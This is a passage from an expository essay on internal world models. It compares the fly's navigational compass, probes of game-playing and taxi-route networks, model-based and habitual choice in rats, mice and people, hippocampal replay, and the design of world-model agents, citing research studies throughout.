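
f( cos(H − H₀) + d cos(G − G₀) )

where H is the fly's heading, G is its goal, H₀ and G₀ are the heading and goal to which that cell responds most, and d is the relative strength of the goal signal. The function f is a curve fitted to the cells' firing. It can't be a straight line. If it were, the waves would cancel when summed over cells with evenly spaced preferences, and the left and right totals would always be equal.

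A simplified version shows how the curve helps. Let f square its input, and let each right-turning cell prefer a heading that is an angle δ to the left of its preferred goal, and each left-turning cell a heading the same angle to the right. With N cells on each side, the difference between the totals is

right − left = 2Nd sin δ sin(G − H)

If the goal is to the right of the heading, the result is positive and the fly turns right. If the two match, the result is zero. Squaring produces a product of heading and goal, which serves the same purpose as the extra unit x₁x₂ in the staircase lamp example. It makes explicit where the goal lies relative to the heading, which no weighted sum of the two bumps would reveal.

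Consistent with this account, activating the cells' endings on one side of the brain made flies turn to that side in 92% of trials. Strongly stimulating a similar-looking cell type had no such effect.

To test memory, Mussells Pires and colleagues blew air at a fly from one direction for 30 seconds, and the fly turned into the wind. They then switched off the air and moved the landmark by 180°. Flies typically turned back to the direction the wind had come from, and some could do this for all six directions tested. Flies with their compass cells silenced still faced the wind while it was blowing, but did not return to its direction afterwards. Evidently, flies need the compass to return to a remembered wind direction, but not to turn towards a wind they can feel. Partly silencing the PFL3 cells reduced the number of directions a fly could return to by about one, roughly as the model predicted.

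The fly may store its goal in the strengths of connections between neurons rather than in the goal bump, since the bump sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term course stayed the same. The bump would then make the stored goal explicit when the fly walks. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* (2025) found that flies kept their preferred angle even after twelve hours without the landmark, but its experiments did not test whether the compass cells are necessary for this.

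The fly's brain uses the heading signal in more than one way. The signal contributes to the travel signal and to steering, and related cells use it to slow the fly down when it faces the wrong way. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (2026), it also stayed aligned with the heading of flies that were following the edge of an odour plume, apparently by remembering the edge's direction. The heading signal is therefore much closer to Sterelny's decoupled representation than the angle of the governor's arms is. It can be a representation even though, as Facchin could point out, every step is still one cell exciting or inhibiting another. Otherwise, the route-finding program in a navigation unit wouldn't use a map either.

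### A game board inside a network

Similar questions are easier to test in artificial networks, because researchers can change any state in them. The best-known case involves Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board in which a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. A move is legal only if it captures something, so its legality depends on the current colours of the discs, which may have changed many times since the game began.

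In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, of the kind behind language models, to predict the next move in Othello games. The network received only lists of moves, encoded as arbitrary symbols, without the board or rules. After training on millions of randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal about once in ten thousand moves. Memorised openings couldn't explain this, because a network trained without games that began with one of the four possible first moves did almost as well on games that began with that move.

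Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover the contents of each square from the network's activity. Nonlinear probes were wrong about 2% of the time on the trained network and about a quarter of the time on an untrained one, so the accuracy did not come from the probe alone. To test whether the network used this information, they altered its activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. The network's predictions then closely matched the legal moves on the altered board, with about 0.1 errors on average, against more than 2.5 when its activity was left unaltered. This worked even for boards that no real game could reach, which could not have appeared in training.

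Linear probes, however, were wrong about a fifth of the time, which suggested that the board was not explicit in the sense neuroscientists usually mean. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained these errors in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The earlier probes had looked for black and white discs, but the network distinguished the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent. Linear probes could recover that distinction almost perfectly, so the representation was explicit, and researchers had nearly missed it because they looked for it in human terms. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move or if it is White's turn, but not both, which is the same exclusive-or pattern that a linear reader could not decode in the lamp example.

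The board represents only the state of the game. The relations between squares, such as which ones lie in a line, may exist only in the connections that use this representation. But those connections are consistent with the relations, since changing a disc changed the legal moves in the appropriate places.

Large language models contain both detectors and something more like maps. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in every conversation and even named it as the most calorific food at McDonald's. The pattern is specific and affects behaviour, but it doesn't mirror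 any relation between the bridge and other places. The paper also mentions probes that recovered longitude and latitude from Llama 2. These coordinates are closer to a map, but recovering them doesn't by itself show that the model uses them to work out, say, which of two cities is further north.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A network can encode its current position in a form that a probe can read and still lack a coherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Almost every turn the networks generated was legal, and a probe could recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

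Predicting legal turns is a weak test, because most intersections in a grid allow much the same turns. Vafa and colleagues therefore used a result from the theory of simple machines about when two histories leave a machine in the same state. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes bring the taxi to different places, the network should allow at least one continuation after only one of them. The network trained on shortest routes passed the test for routes to the same place only about a tenth of the time. The street map that the researchers reconstructed to fit the networks' output contained streets that don't exist, some passing over other streets at impossible angles.

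This mattered when the networks had to take detours. For the network trained on shortest routes, forcing a detour at about one turn in a hundred reduced the share of valid journeys from nearly all to about two-thirds. A network trained on random wandering was affected much less. Similarly, in Othello, the network trained on random games passed the coherence tests far more often than one trained on championship games. Experts reach only a small part of the possible positions, so a network that imitates them can predict moves well without learning the structure of the rest of the game. This also makes the two sets of results compatible, because the clearest evidence that a network represents the board came from randomly generated games.

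In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would apply what it had learned to a related problem. They trained one on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on each planet. A program that searched for the formula behind these predictions found odd formulas that changed with the sample of solar systems, rather than Newton's law of gravity. Othello networks tested in the same way tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves.

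The planet result does not rule out a good model of planetary motion, because such a model need not include gravity. Kepler described orbits accurately before Newton explained them with a force. The changing formulas are more telling because they suggest that the network had no single substitute for Newton's law that it could apply everywhere.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes such cases generally with the "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a network often captures real regularities, but in many locally reliable pieces and in terms that don't match the natural variables of the thing modelled. This is partly because a network built from the most common kind of artificial neuron fits its data with a patchwork of flat surfaces, each with its own simple formula. The pieces can agree closely on familiar cases without following from any shared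 principle.

Networks don't always stay fragmented. Beckmann and Queloz describe *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to get new examples right. Its internal complexity falls at the same time, as if one rule had replaced many stored answers. And the taxi and planet networks each learned from a single kind of sequence, so we can't infer from their failures how coherent the maps are in a language model trained on far more varied material.

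### Translating activity into text

Probes find only what researchers think to look for, as the search for black and white discs showed. A newer approach translates a network's internal activity into ordinary sentences.

A translator of this kind is still a decoder, and its output is explicit to the person reading it but not necessarily to the network. It may also produce a plausible sentence when the activity contains only part of that information. If it translated some activity in the Othello network as "the corner disc is mine", researchers could test the translation using Li and colleagues' method. They would change the activity until the translation changed, then see whether the network's moves changed to match.

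### A compass with no sign of a forecast

By that standard, the fly's compass is one of the best-supported explicit representations in any brain. Other cells read it directly, it can be wrong, several processes use it, and shifting its heading signal makes the fly turn. In the dark, the ring computes the next heading from the current one and the fly's own turning, so it also meets the definition of a world model, though only for a single variable.

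But the bump normally moves with turns the fly is making. None of these experiments showed the bump sweeping through several possible headings while the fly stood still, before it chose one. Seelig and Jayaraman's recordings were too imprecise to tell whether the bump marks the fly's present heading or its next one, and even a bump that ran slightly ahead of the body would not show that the fly was trying out alternatives. The circuit can steer without this because the difference between the heading and the goal determines which way to turn.

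## Using a model to choose: planning compared with habit

A rat at a fork in a maze usually can't see the food, so it lacks a signal as direct as the one the fly uses to steer. It could rely on a stored preference for whichever turn has led to food in the past, which researchers call *model-free* choice. Or it could use what it knows about where each passage leads to work out which is worth more now, which they call *model-based* choice, or planning. The two methods usually produce the same behaviour, so experimenters have had to create situations in which they produce different behaviour.

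### Two ways through one maze

Suppose an animal is in a maze with a single fork. A left turn leads to a room with food at the far end, and a right turn leads to a room with water at the far end. The food is worth 10 to the animal and the water is worth 6.

A model-free learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, which estimates how much reward will follow. After each action it corrects the number:

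Q(s, a) := Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the action brought, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets is the *prediction error*, which measures how much better or worse things now look than the learner expected.

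Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1 and all the values start at zero. On the first run to the left, the turn brings no reward and leads to a room that has no value yet, so the value of turning left stays at zero. The animal then walks up to the food and eats, and the value of doing so rises to 5. On the second run, the turn leads to a room whose best action is worth 5, so the value of turning left rises to 2.5. After many runs to each side, turning left has a value of 10 and turning right has a value of 6, so the animal goes left.

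The stored 10 is explicit because the process that chooses can read it directly. But it represents only how good the turn is, so it would still be 10 if the passage led to something else the animal liked as much.

A model-based learner stores where each action leads and, separately, what each outcome is worth. At the fork it computes

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)[R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, R(s′) is the reward there, and the sum runs over all the possible next situations. The probabilities are a world model in the sense used here. Nothing in this maze is uncertain, so the planner also gets 10 for left and 6 for right, and also goes left.

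Suppose the animal eats the same food outside the maze, falls ill and no longer wants it. The planner changes the food's value from 10 to 0, compares 0 with 6 and goes right on its next run. The model-free learner still goes left, because it updates an action's value only after taking that action. With the numbers above, it makes three trips to food it doesn't want. The first lowers the value of eating to 5, the second lowers the value of turning left to 7.5, and the third lowers the value of turning left to 5, which is less than the 6 for turning right.

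Planning takes more computation than looking up a number, however, even when the planner can ignore most of the possible sequences of turns. A maze with fourteen forks has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, of them. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the trade-off. Planning is slow and takes a lot of computation, but a planner can immediately apply new information to distant choices. Model-free choice is fast and takes little computation, but the learner discards information about what its actions led to and has to learn from more experience.

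### Storing where actions lead

An animal could also store something in between. The *successor representation* records, for each action, how many visits to each place the animal can expect to make afterwards if it behaves as usual. If M(s, a, x) is the expected number of visits to place x, with later visits counting for less, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) R(x)

In the example, turning left predicts one visit to the food and none to the water, so its value is 1 × 10 + 0 × 6 = 10. When the food becomes worthless, the same sum gives 0, and the animal goes right. It makes the same choice as the planner without working through the maze step by step.

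Blocking a passage shows the difference between planning and habit. Suppose the experimenter puts the animal straight into the left-hand room, where it finds a new barrier in front of the food. A planner changes one entry in its world model, so that walking forward in that room no longer leads to food. The next time it is at the fork, it uses the model to predict that turning left won't lead to food, and goes right.

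An animal with a successor representation learns that it can't reach the food from inside the room. But it stores a separate prediction for turning left at the fork, built up over earlier runs from there. That prediction still includes one visit to the food, so the animal turns left. It will correct the prediction only by making the turn again, much as a model-free learner corrects its values.

The totals also depend on the animal's old preferences. Suppose the left-hand room had also always contained nuts worth 8, which the animal ignored because the food was better. Once the food is worthless, a planner would turn left for the nuts. An animal using the successor representation turns right, because the representation predicts no visits to the nuts if the animal never visited them before.

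| What changes | Stored values | Successor representation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food becomes worthless | left | right | right |
| Barrier in front of the food | left | left | right |
| Food becomes worthless, but nuts are in the same room | left, for the food | right | left, for the nuts |

Partly because of such cases, Akam, Costa and Dayan suggest that model-based and model-free learning may be better seen as a spectrum than as two categories. The distinction is also unclear in current AI. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that one system can learn from the same data both to choose actions and to predict their results.

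### Learning a maze without food

For much of the early twentieth century, many psychologists explained maze learning by connections between stimuli and responses that grew stronger with experience. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), their favourite analogy was a telephone switchboard. Edward Tolman thought instead that a rat builds something like a map, and can do so before it has any reason to use one.

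In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this with hungry rats in a maze of fourteen T-shaped junctions. Each rat ran once a day. One group always found food at the end, a second never did, and a third found none until day 11. The third group improved little before then, but according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, they performed as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. *Tell me why* (2024) adds that they even became faster.

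The update rule in the example can't explain this. Ten days without food would leave every value at zero, and the value of the first meal would spread back by only one junction per run. Some model-free rules are faster because they give credit to every turn of a successful run at once. But under such a rule, the rats that always found food should have improved just as suddenly after their first meal, whereas they improved gradually. The late-fed rats must have learned something during their days without food. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

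It is less clear that the rats learned a map. *Tell me why* notes that leaving the maze was itself a small reward. The rats might therefore have stored slightly higher values for the correct turns, which made little difference until they had a reason to hurry.

Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran a simpler test that mostly avoids this problem. They used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. During training, the rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, and their only reward for reaching either end was returning to a cage with other rats. Each day for seven days, they made two runs to each side. The experimenters then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On their first run after this, the hungry rats went left significantly more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the opposite.

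Both arms had led to the same mild reward equally often, so stored values would have given the rats no reason to prefer either. The rats could use what they had learned to serve two different needs, as Papineau's test for a decoupled representation requires. But a successor representation would have been enough to guide their choice, because only the value of food and water had changed.

A full map should also help an animal choose a route it has never taken. In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by an indirect path, then blocked it and offered many others that fanned out from the same table. They reported that many rats chose a path pointing towards the food. This "sunburst maze" became some of the best-known evidence for maps in rats, but *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) concludes from a meta-analysis that the result replicates poorly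 and that there is little evidence for shortcutting. Latent learning is therefore better supported than shortcutting, which Tolman also took as evidence for maps.

### Making a reward worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave rats a problem similar to the example of the worthless food. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind without pressing. The experimenters then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and gave the control rats an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let all the rats press the lever again, but delivered no food.

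The rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control rats. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite couldn't explain the difference. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which the two foods alternated within each session instead of appearing on separate days.

The final test must be done without food, because otherwise a model-free rat could press the lever, find the food disgusting and learn from that. The absence of food discourages pressing in both groups, so the evidence is the difference in how much they press. Many experimenters now train each animal on two levers that deliver different foods, and test whether it avoids the lever for the food it now dislikes.

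A rat that passes this test has learned separately that pressing the lever produces a certain food and that it no longer wants that food. It combines the two in a situation it has never been in before. Passing is therefore good evidence that the rat can use its knowledge of the outcome in a new way, which is a large part of explicit representation under the proposed criterion.

But the rat need not imagine itself pressing the lever and eating the pellet. *Learning through Simulation*, by Aronowitz and Lombrozo, describes a puzzle that people can solve with or without such a simulation. A wide glass and a narrow glass of the same height contain water to the same level, and the puzzle is which will spill first if both are tipped at the same rate. People who close their eyes and turn their hands as if holding the glasses often realise that the wide one will. They can also work out the answer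 from a diagram and some geometry. The answer alone doesn't reveal which method a person used, and a rat's not pressing the lever doesn't reveal whether it imagined the outcome.

A successor representation could also produce the result. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) uses this idea to explain the effects of brain damage. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, stop adjusting their preferences when a reward changes in value. Rats with damage to a neighbouring part continue to adjust them even after very long training. These effects could occur because the first part is for planning and the second for habit, but they could also occur if the first part computes values from a successor representation, without planning.

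A change in the food's value also does not always affect lever pressing as easily as it affects the choice at the fork in the worked example. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and were then made ill once by an injection. They later pressed less only if the experimenters had let them taste the sugar again after the illness. Apparently, the rats had to discover from the taste that they no longer liked it.

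Balleine and colleagues then trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get the sugar. Half the rats received the injection straight afterwards, and the others six hours later, when they would no longer connect the illness with the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the final action less than the others did, but performed the earlier one just as much. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the earlier action but not the final one.

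A planner that stored a single value for sugar would have changed both actions together. Balleine and colleagues think a simpler process partly controls actions close to the reward, in which the animal is attracted or repelled by whatever it associates with the food. If they are right, a drop in the last action before a reward is weaker evidence of planning than a drop in an earlier action.

### When a choice becomes a habit

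Rats don't always pass the devaluation test. Akam, Costa and Dayan summarise research in which animals at first adjusted a learned action when its outcome lost value, but stopped doing so after extensive training under suitable conditions. Many researchers interpret this as a shift from planning to using stored values, which would save effort in familiar situations.

*Stimulus control of habits* (2023) reports an example of the failure. Rats learned which of two levers to press for each of two signals, with sugar pellets as the reward. The researchers then gave some of the rats an aversion to the pellets. In a test without pellets, these rats kept pressing the correct lever for each signal about as much as the others did. They pressed much less when the researchers delivered pellets again, so they did dislike the pellets, but the dislike had little effect on their pressing until the pellets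 arrived.

The shift doesn't always go from planning to habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) reports that in some rats, lever pressing was insensitive to devaluation at the start of learning. The researchers devalued the food by a gentler method, letting the rats eat as much of it as they liked for an hour before the test. Rats may also fail the test for reasons other than habit. In Balleine and colleagues' experiments, for instance, rats that hadn't tasted the sugar again might have known what the lever produced.

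### Choosing in two steps

A devaluation experiment gives only a few informative choices per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that distinguishes planning from habit on every trial. Seventeen people completed 201 trials each.

In each trial, a person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Suppose A leads to a green screen 70% of the time and to a blue one 30% of the time, while B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, each with its own chance of winning money. These chances drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so people have to keep learning.

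The informative trials are those on which something unusual happens. Say a person picks A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. The simplest model-free learner raises the value of A, because choosing A ended in a win. A planner raises the value of the blue screen. If the screen's value goes up by 0.1, then B gains 0.07, because it usually leads there, and A gains only 0.03. The planner therefore becomes more likely to switch to B:

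| Last trial | Simplest model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| usual screen, win | repeat | repeat |
| unusual screen, win | repeat | switch |
| usual screen, no win | switch | switch |
| unusual screen, no win | switch | repeat |

Daw and colleagues found signs of both. People repeated their choice more often after a win, as a model-free learner would, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the screen was the usual one. Looking at individuals, the researchers estimated a positive effect of winning in 14 of the 17 people, a positive effect of the planner's kind in 10, and both in 7. They then fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices:

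Q = w Q_planner + (1 − w) Q_model-free

The median w was 0.39, so model-free values had somewhat more influence than planning.

Daw and colleagues also scanned people's brains during the task. Researchers had associated activity in the ventral striatum with model-free prediction errors, and expected it to reflect only stored values. It reflected both stored values and planning, and planning influenced it more in people whose choices depended more on planning. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence against a separate model-free system in the brain. The result fits the idea of a spectrum better than that of two independent mechanisms competing for control.

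*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) reports from simulations that, oddly, planning doesn't improve performance in this task. Akam, Costa and Dayan found the same. Even with the best settings, their simulated model-free learner won 55.8% of the time and their planner 55.7%, while choosing at random won 50%. Human volunteers may plan anyway because the experimenters have told them how the task works, but an animal is likely to use an easier strategy, such as always making the same choice.

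### Habits that look like plans

Researchers who want to use the task with animals therefore have to increase the rewards for planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated a version in which each symbol leads to its usual screen 80% of the time and each screen has only one option. One screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every fifty trials. In this version, planning is rewarded on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for simple model-free learning. But the changes also make it easier to mistake other strategies for planning.

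Even the simple model-free learner starts to show the planner's pattern. When it strongly prefers one symbol, that symbol is usually the right one, and a right choice is especially likely to end in a win on the usual screen or a loss on the unusual one. The learner then tends to repeat its choice because it already preferred that symbol, but the combination of screen and outcome appears to be the cause. Researchers can remove this effect by accounting for whether each choice was the right one at the time.

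That correction doesn't distinguish planning from a more complex habit. A learner could follow a fixed rule of picking A after a win on green or a loss on blue, and B otherwise. This rule reproduces all four entries in the planner's column without requiring the learner to predict where A will lead. The learner treats the last outcome as a cue and can learn what to do after each cue by ordinary model-free learning. Researchers can tell the two apart because this learner, unlike a planner, ignores everything before the last trial.

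A still better strategy is to use all recent wins and losses to estimate which screen is currently more likely to give a win, then pick A if it is green and B if it is blue. In the simulations, this strategy won about as often as planning and produced very similar choices. Akam, Costa and Dayan could tell the two apart by fitting both models to the data, but they had sessions of 10,000 trials from learners whose methods they knew exactly. They expect the distinction to be harder to make with real animals.

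They call the estimate of which screen is better a form of world model. By the definitions used here, it is only a state representation, because it doesn't include what choosing A leads to. The learner keeps this explicit representation up to date and uses it sensibly, but still doesn't plan. An observer who inferred from the learner's choices that it had a world model would be wrong.

Akam, Costa and Dayan think this strategy is unlikely to explain most of the human results, because people usually complete only about 200 trials and know the structure of the task from the start. But it may explain how people, after much more practice, can still make planner-like choices while doing a demanding second task. A commuter might similarly begin by comparing every route to work and eventually take one route at rush hour and another at other times, without still working out where each road leads.

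### Changing where the choices lead

One remedy is to change where each choice leads, as well as the rewards. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the task in which a thirsty mouse pokes its nose into a top or bottom port, lighting up a port on the left or right that may then deliver water. The top port might usually lead to the left and the bottom one to the right, but from time to time these connections reverse. After a reversal, a habit such as "after water on the left, choose the top" becomes the wrong one, while a planner only has to relearn where each port leads.

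The researchers analysed 230,237 trials from 17 mice. By the end of a block of trials in which one choice was better, the mice chose it 68% of the time. They adapted somewhat faster when the connections reversed than when the rewards did, with time constants of 17.6 and 22.7 trials.

The mice's choices didn't follow the four-part pattern in the table, at least from one trial to the next. A planner that has to relearn the connections also departs from that pattern, so this isn't evidence against planning. If the top port leads where it usually does, the planner becomes more confident in that connection and more likely to choose the top again, whether or not water follows. The mice showed this effect, and they were also more likely to repeat a choice that had brought water. The best-fitting model combined planning with model-free learning, but also needed extra features, such as forgetting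 about options the mice hadn't recently tried and a tendency to repeat old choices.

Reversing the connections rules out simple habits but not a successor representation. Only one step separates the choice from the port that delivers water, so the expected number of visits to that port after a choice equals the probability of reaching it in a planner's world model. An experiment to distinguish planning from a successor representation would need a longer maze, with a change in the middle that the animal discovers without starting from the beginning.

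Akam and colleagues also recorded 2,385 neurons in four of the mice, which gives more direct evidence than choices do. The neurons were in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, and their activity predicted which side port a choice would lead to, not merely whether the choice was a good one. The activity also reflected whether the prediction had come true. Using light to interfere with this area disrupted the mice's use of what they had just learned about the connections, but water still reinforced the choices that came before it.

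Choosing by stored values alone would not require such a prediction, because the values contain no information about which port comes next. The evidence also meets much of the standard that the fly's compass meets, because it combines a readable internal state with an intervention that affects behaviour in a specific way. But the prediction extends only one step ahead, to the next port to light up. In a longer maze, a planner would have to combine several such predictions before moving.

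## Simulation apart from the present: replay in brains and look-ahead in networks

A planner that combines several predictions before it moves is running a simulation. In its simplest form, simulation is a loop:

1. Set a starting state, usually the present one.
2. Propose an action.
3. Use the world model to predict the state that follows.
4. Evaluate the predicted state.
5. Go back to step 2, either from the predicted state, to look further ahead, or from the starting state, to try something else.

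The system then takes the action with the best simulated results. Errors build up because each prediction starts from the previous one. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake spoils everything after it, a ten-step simulation is right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a predictor, which handles one step, from a simulator, which can chain steps together well enough to help with decisions. The mouse needed only a predictor to anticipate which port would light up next.

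To show that a system runs this loop, researchers need to find internal activity that represents states other than the system's current one, in an order its actions could produce. The evidence is stronger if the system has never been through that sequence, since otherwise the activity could be a memory. Researchers should also find signs that the system compares or rejects options, and changing the sequence should change what the system does. They have met more of these conditions in artificial networks than in brains.

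### Sequences that run ahead to a goal

As a rat moves around, many neurons in its hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, fire only when the rat is in a particular place. These *place cells* fire one after another as the rat runs along a route. When it pauses or sleeps, the same cells sometimes fire in sequence again within a fraction of a second. Neuroscientists call this *replay*, and they can decode the route from the cells' activity.

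Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded replay in four rats looking for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. Each rat alternated between searching for chocolate in an unpredictable well and getting more from a well called Home, which stayed the same all day. Home moved to a new place each day, and the unpredictable well was different each time for the first 19 trials of the day, so each of those early trips Home combined a start and a goal in a new way.

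The researchers recorded between 103 and 250 active neurons at once. They found 144 to 373 sequences per session, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and two metres of the arena. Sequences that started elsewhere ended at Home more often than at any other well. They also matched the path the rat was about to take much better than the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. When the rat next went somewhere other than Home, the sequences tended to match that path, and Home appeared in them less.

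Sequences that match new combinations of start and goal are hard to explain as recordings of past trips. But the arena had no obstacles, so a rat that knew where it was and where Home was could head straight there, much as the fly turns towards its goal. Pfeiffer and Foster acknowledge that they don't know whether the sequences would trace routes around barriers. They also didn't alter the sequences, which might have reflected a decision that another part of the brain had already made. Earlier experiments that they cite used electrical stimulation to disrupt the bursts of activity in which replay occurs, and this impaired rats' working memory. That is evidence that the bursts matter, but it doesn't show whether the route in a particular sequence guides the rat's next choice.

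### Replay that did not predict the next choice

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, tested this more directly with an eight-arm maze. On each trial, a rat visited a home port, waited at one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it plenty of time to plan, and then chose an arm. Only one arm gave a large reward. After the rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the reward moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search again.

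In the four rats studied, replay before a choice was only slightly and inconsistently biased towards the arm the rat was about to choose. It most favoured the arm that had held the reward before the reward last moved. That arm accounted for about 20% of the replay of distant places while rats were searching, compared with 12.5% if all eight arms had been equally likely. Rats kept replaying an old goal through at least two further moves of the reward, although they had soon stopped favouring it in their choices. They also replayed arms they had not visited recently more than ones they had just left.

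Replay also did not explain individual choices. Rats averaged less than one replay per trial of the arm they were about to visit. They did not replay the correct arm less often before mistakes than before correct choices, and one rat replayed it more often before mistakes. Classifying trials as correct or mistaken by the amounts of replay gave results at or close to chance. Rats were neither more nor less likely to go to the previous goal after replaying it. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay preserves memories of important or neglected places.

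They also suggest an explanation for the earlier evidence of planning. Replay of the current goal increased consistently only after a rat had received about five rewards there. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats returned to Home repeatedly, so they may have replayed it because they had often been rewarded there. This would explain why so many sequences ended at Home, but it explains less well why the sequences matched the rats' paths to other places.

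The two tasks may also have required different amounts of planning. Gillespie and colleagues' rats knew the maze well and, once they had found the reward, needed to remember only one arm, as *Portia* may have remembered only one post. A rat has more to work out in an arena where every trip is new. Even so, planning is a less likely function of replay in general than the 2013 results suggested. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* also argues that replay is unlikely to underlie route planning, because most replay in its maze occurred at the main reward site between trials, and very little occurred where the rats had to choose. By contrast, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports that sequences in the three seconds before a run differed according to where the animal was about to go.

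Replay may support planning at some times and preserve memories at others. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths before a choice, and did so more when planning was more useful. After they learned the result and had no choice to make, they tended to replay paths they had visited less in the recent past.

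Whatever its function, replay can include sequences that were never experienced. Gillespie and colleagues cite studies in which rats replayed shortcuts they had never used and places they could see but not reach. In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019) taught people a rule for ordering objects and then showed them new objects in a scrambled order. When the people rested afterwards, their brains replayed the new objects in the order the rule implied rather than the order they had seen. A simulator also has to produce new sequences from general rules, although these people had no action to choose.

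### Steering with remote places

Replay lasts a fraction of a second and also occurs during sleep, so it may not be under the animal's control. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) tested whether rats can activate their representation of a distant place on purpose.

The rats first ran on a ball-shaped treadmill that moved them through a virtual arena. They got a reward each time they reached a tall marker, which then moved somewhere else. After about 40 minutes, the researchers had enough data to train a decoder that estimated a rat's position from its hippocampal activity. They then disconnected the treadmill and used the decoder's output to update the rat's virtual position ten times a second. To reach the marker, the rat had to produce the hippocampal activity it would normally produce there.

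Three rats could do this. They took 15.1 seconds on average to reach a marker, compared with 6.9 seconds when running, though decoding added a few seconds. The researchers calculated that the same paths would have taken much longer to reach markers in other places, which suggests that the rats weren't moving around the arena at random. The rats usually kept running on the disconnected treadmill at first, but in 10 of 161 trials they stayed still, and they reached the marker every time. A fourth rat failed at this task and the next one.

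In the second task, the rat stayed in the centre of the arena and used the same activity to move an object to the marker and hold it there. Rats did this with the treadmill almost still in 38 periods of at least eight seconds, the longest lasting 44 seconds. Performance didn't depend on the brief bursts in which replay usually occurs.

This is much better evidence of control than replay provides. The rats repeatedly activated representations of places where they weren't, and kept them active for several seconds to get a reward. But the marker was visible throughout, and the display showed each rat the effect of its brain activity almost immediately. The rat could therefore correct its position without predicting anything, by watching the screen as a person does with a computer cursor.

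*Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* removed one of these aids. Rats learned to activate the representation of a place the experimenters had chosen, without a specific cue. This is offline use by the definition given here, but the activity usually jumped directly to the chosen place instead of moving along a path towards it. The rats could set a state other than the present one, as the first step of the loop requires, but the experiment didn't test whether they could work out what would follow from it.

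### Agents that learn inside their own model

In an artificial agent with a separate simulator, engineers can point to the part that makes the predictions. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, sets out the usual design. The agent has a running memory *h* and a compact description *z* of the current situation. After each action *a*, it updates the memory:

h′ = H(h, z, a)

It can then get the next description in either of two ways:

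- from the senses: z′ ~ q(z′ | h′, x′), where x′ is what the agent now observes
- from imagination: z′ ~ p(z′ | h′), with no observation

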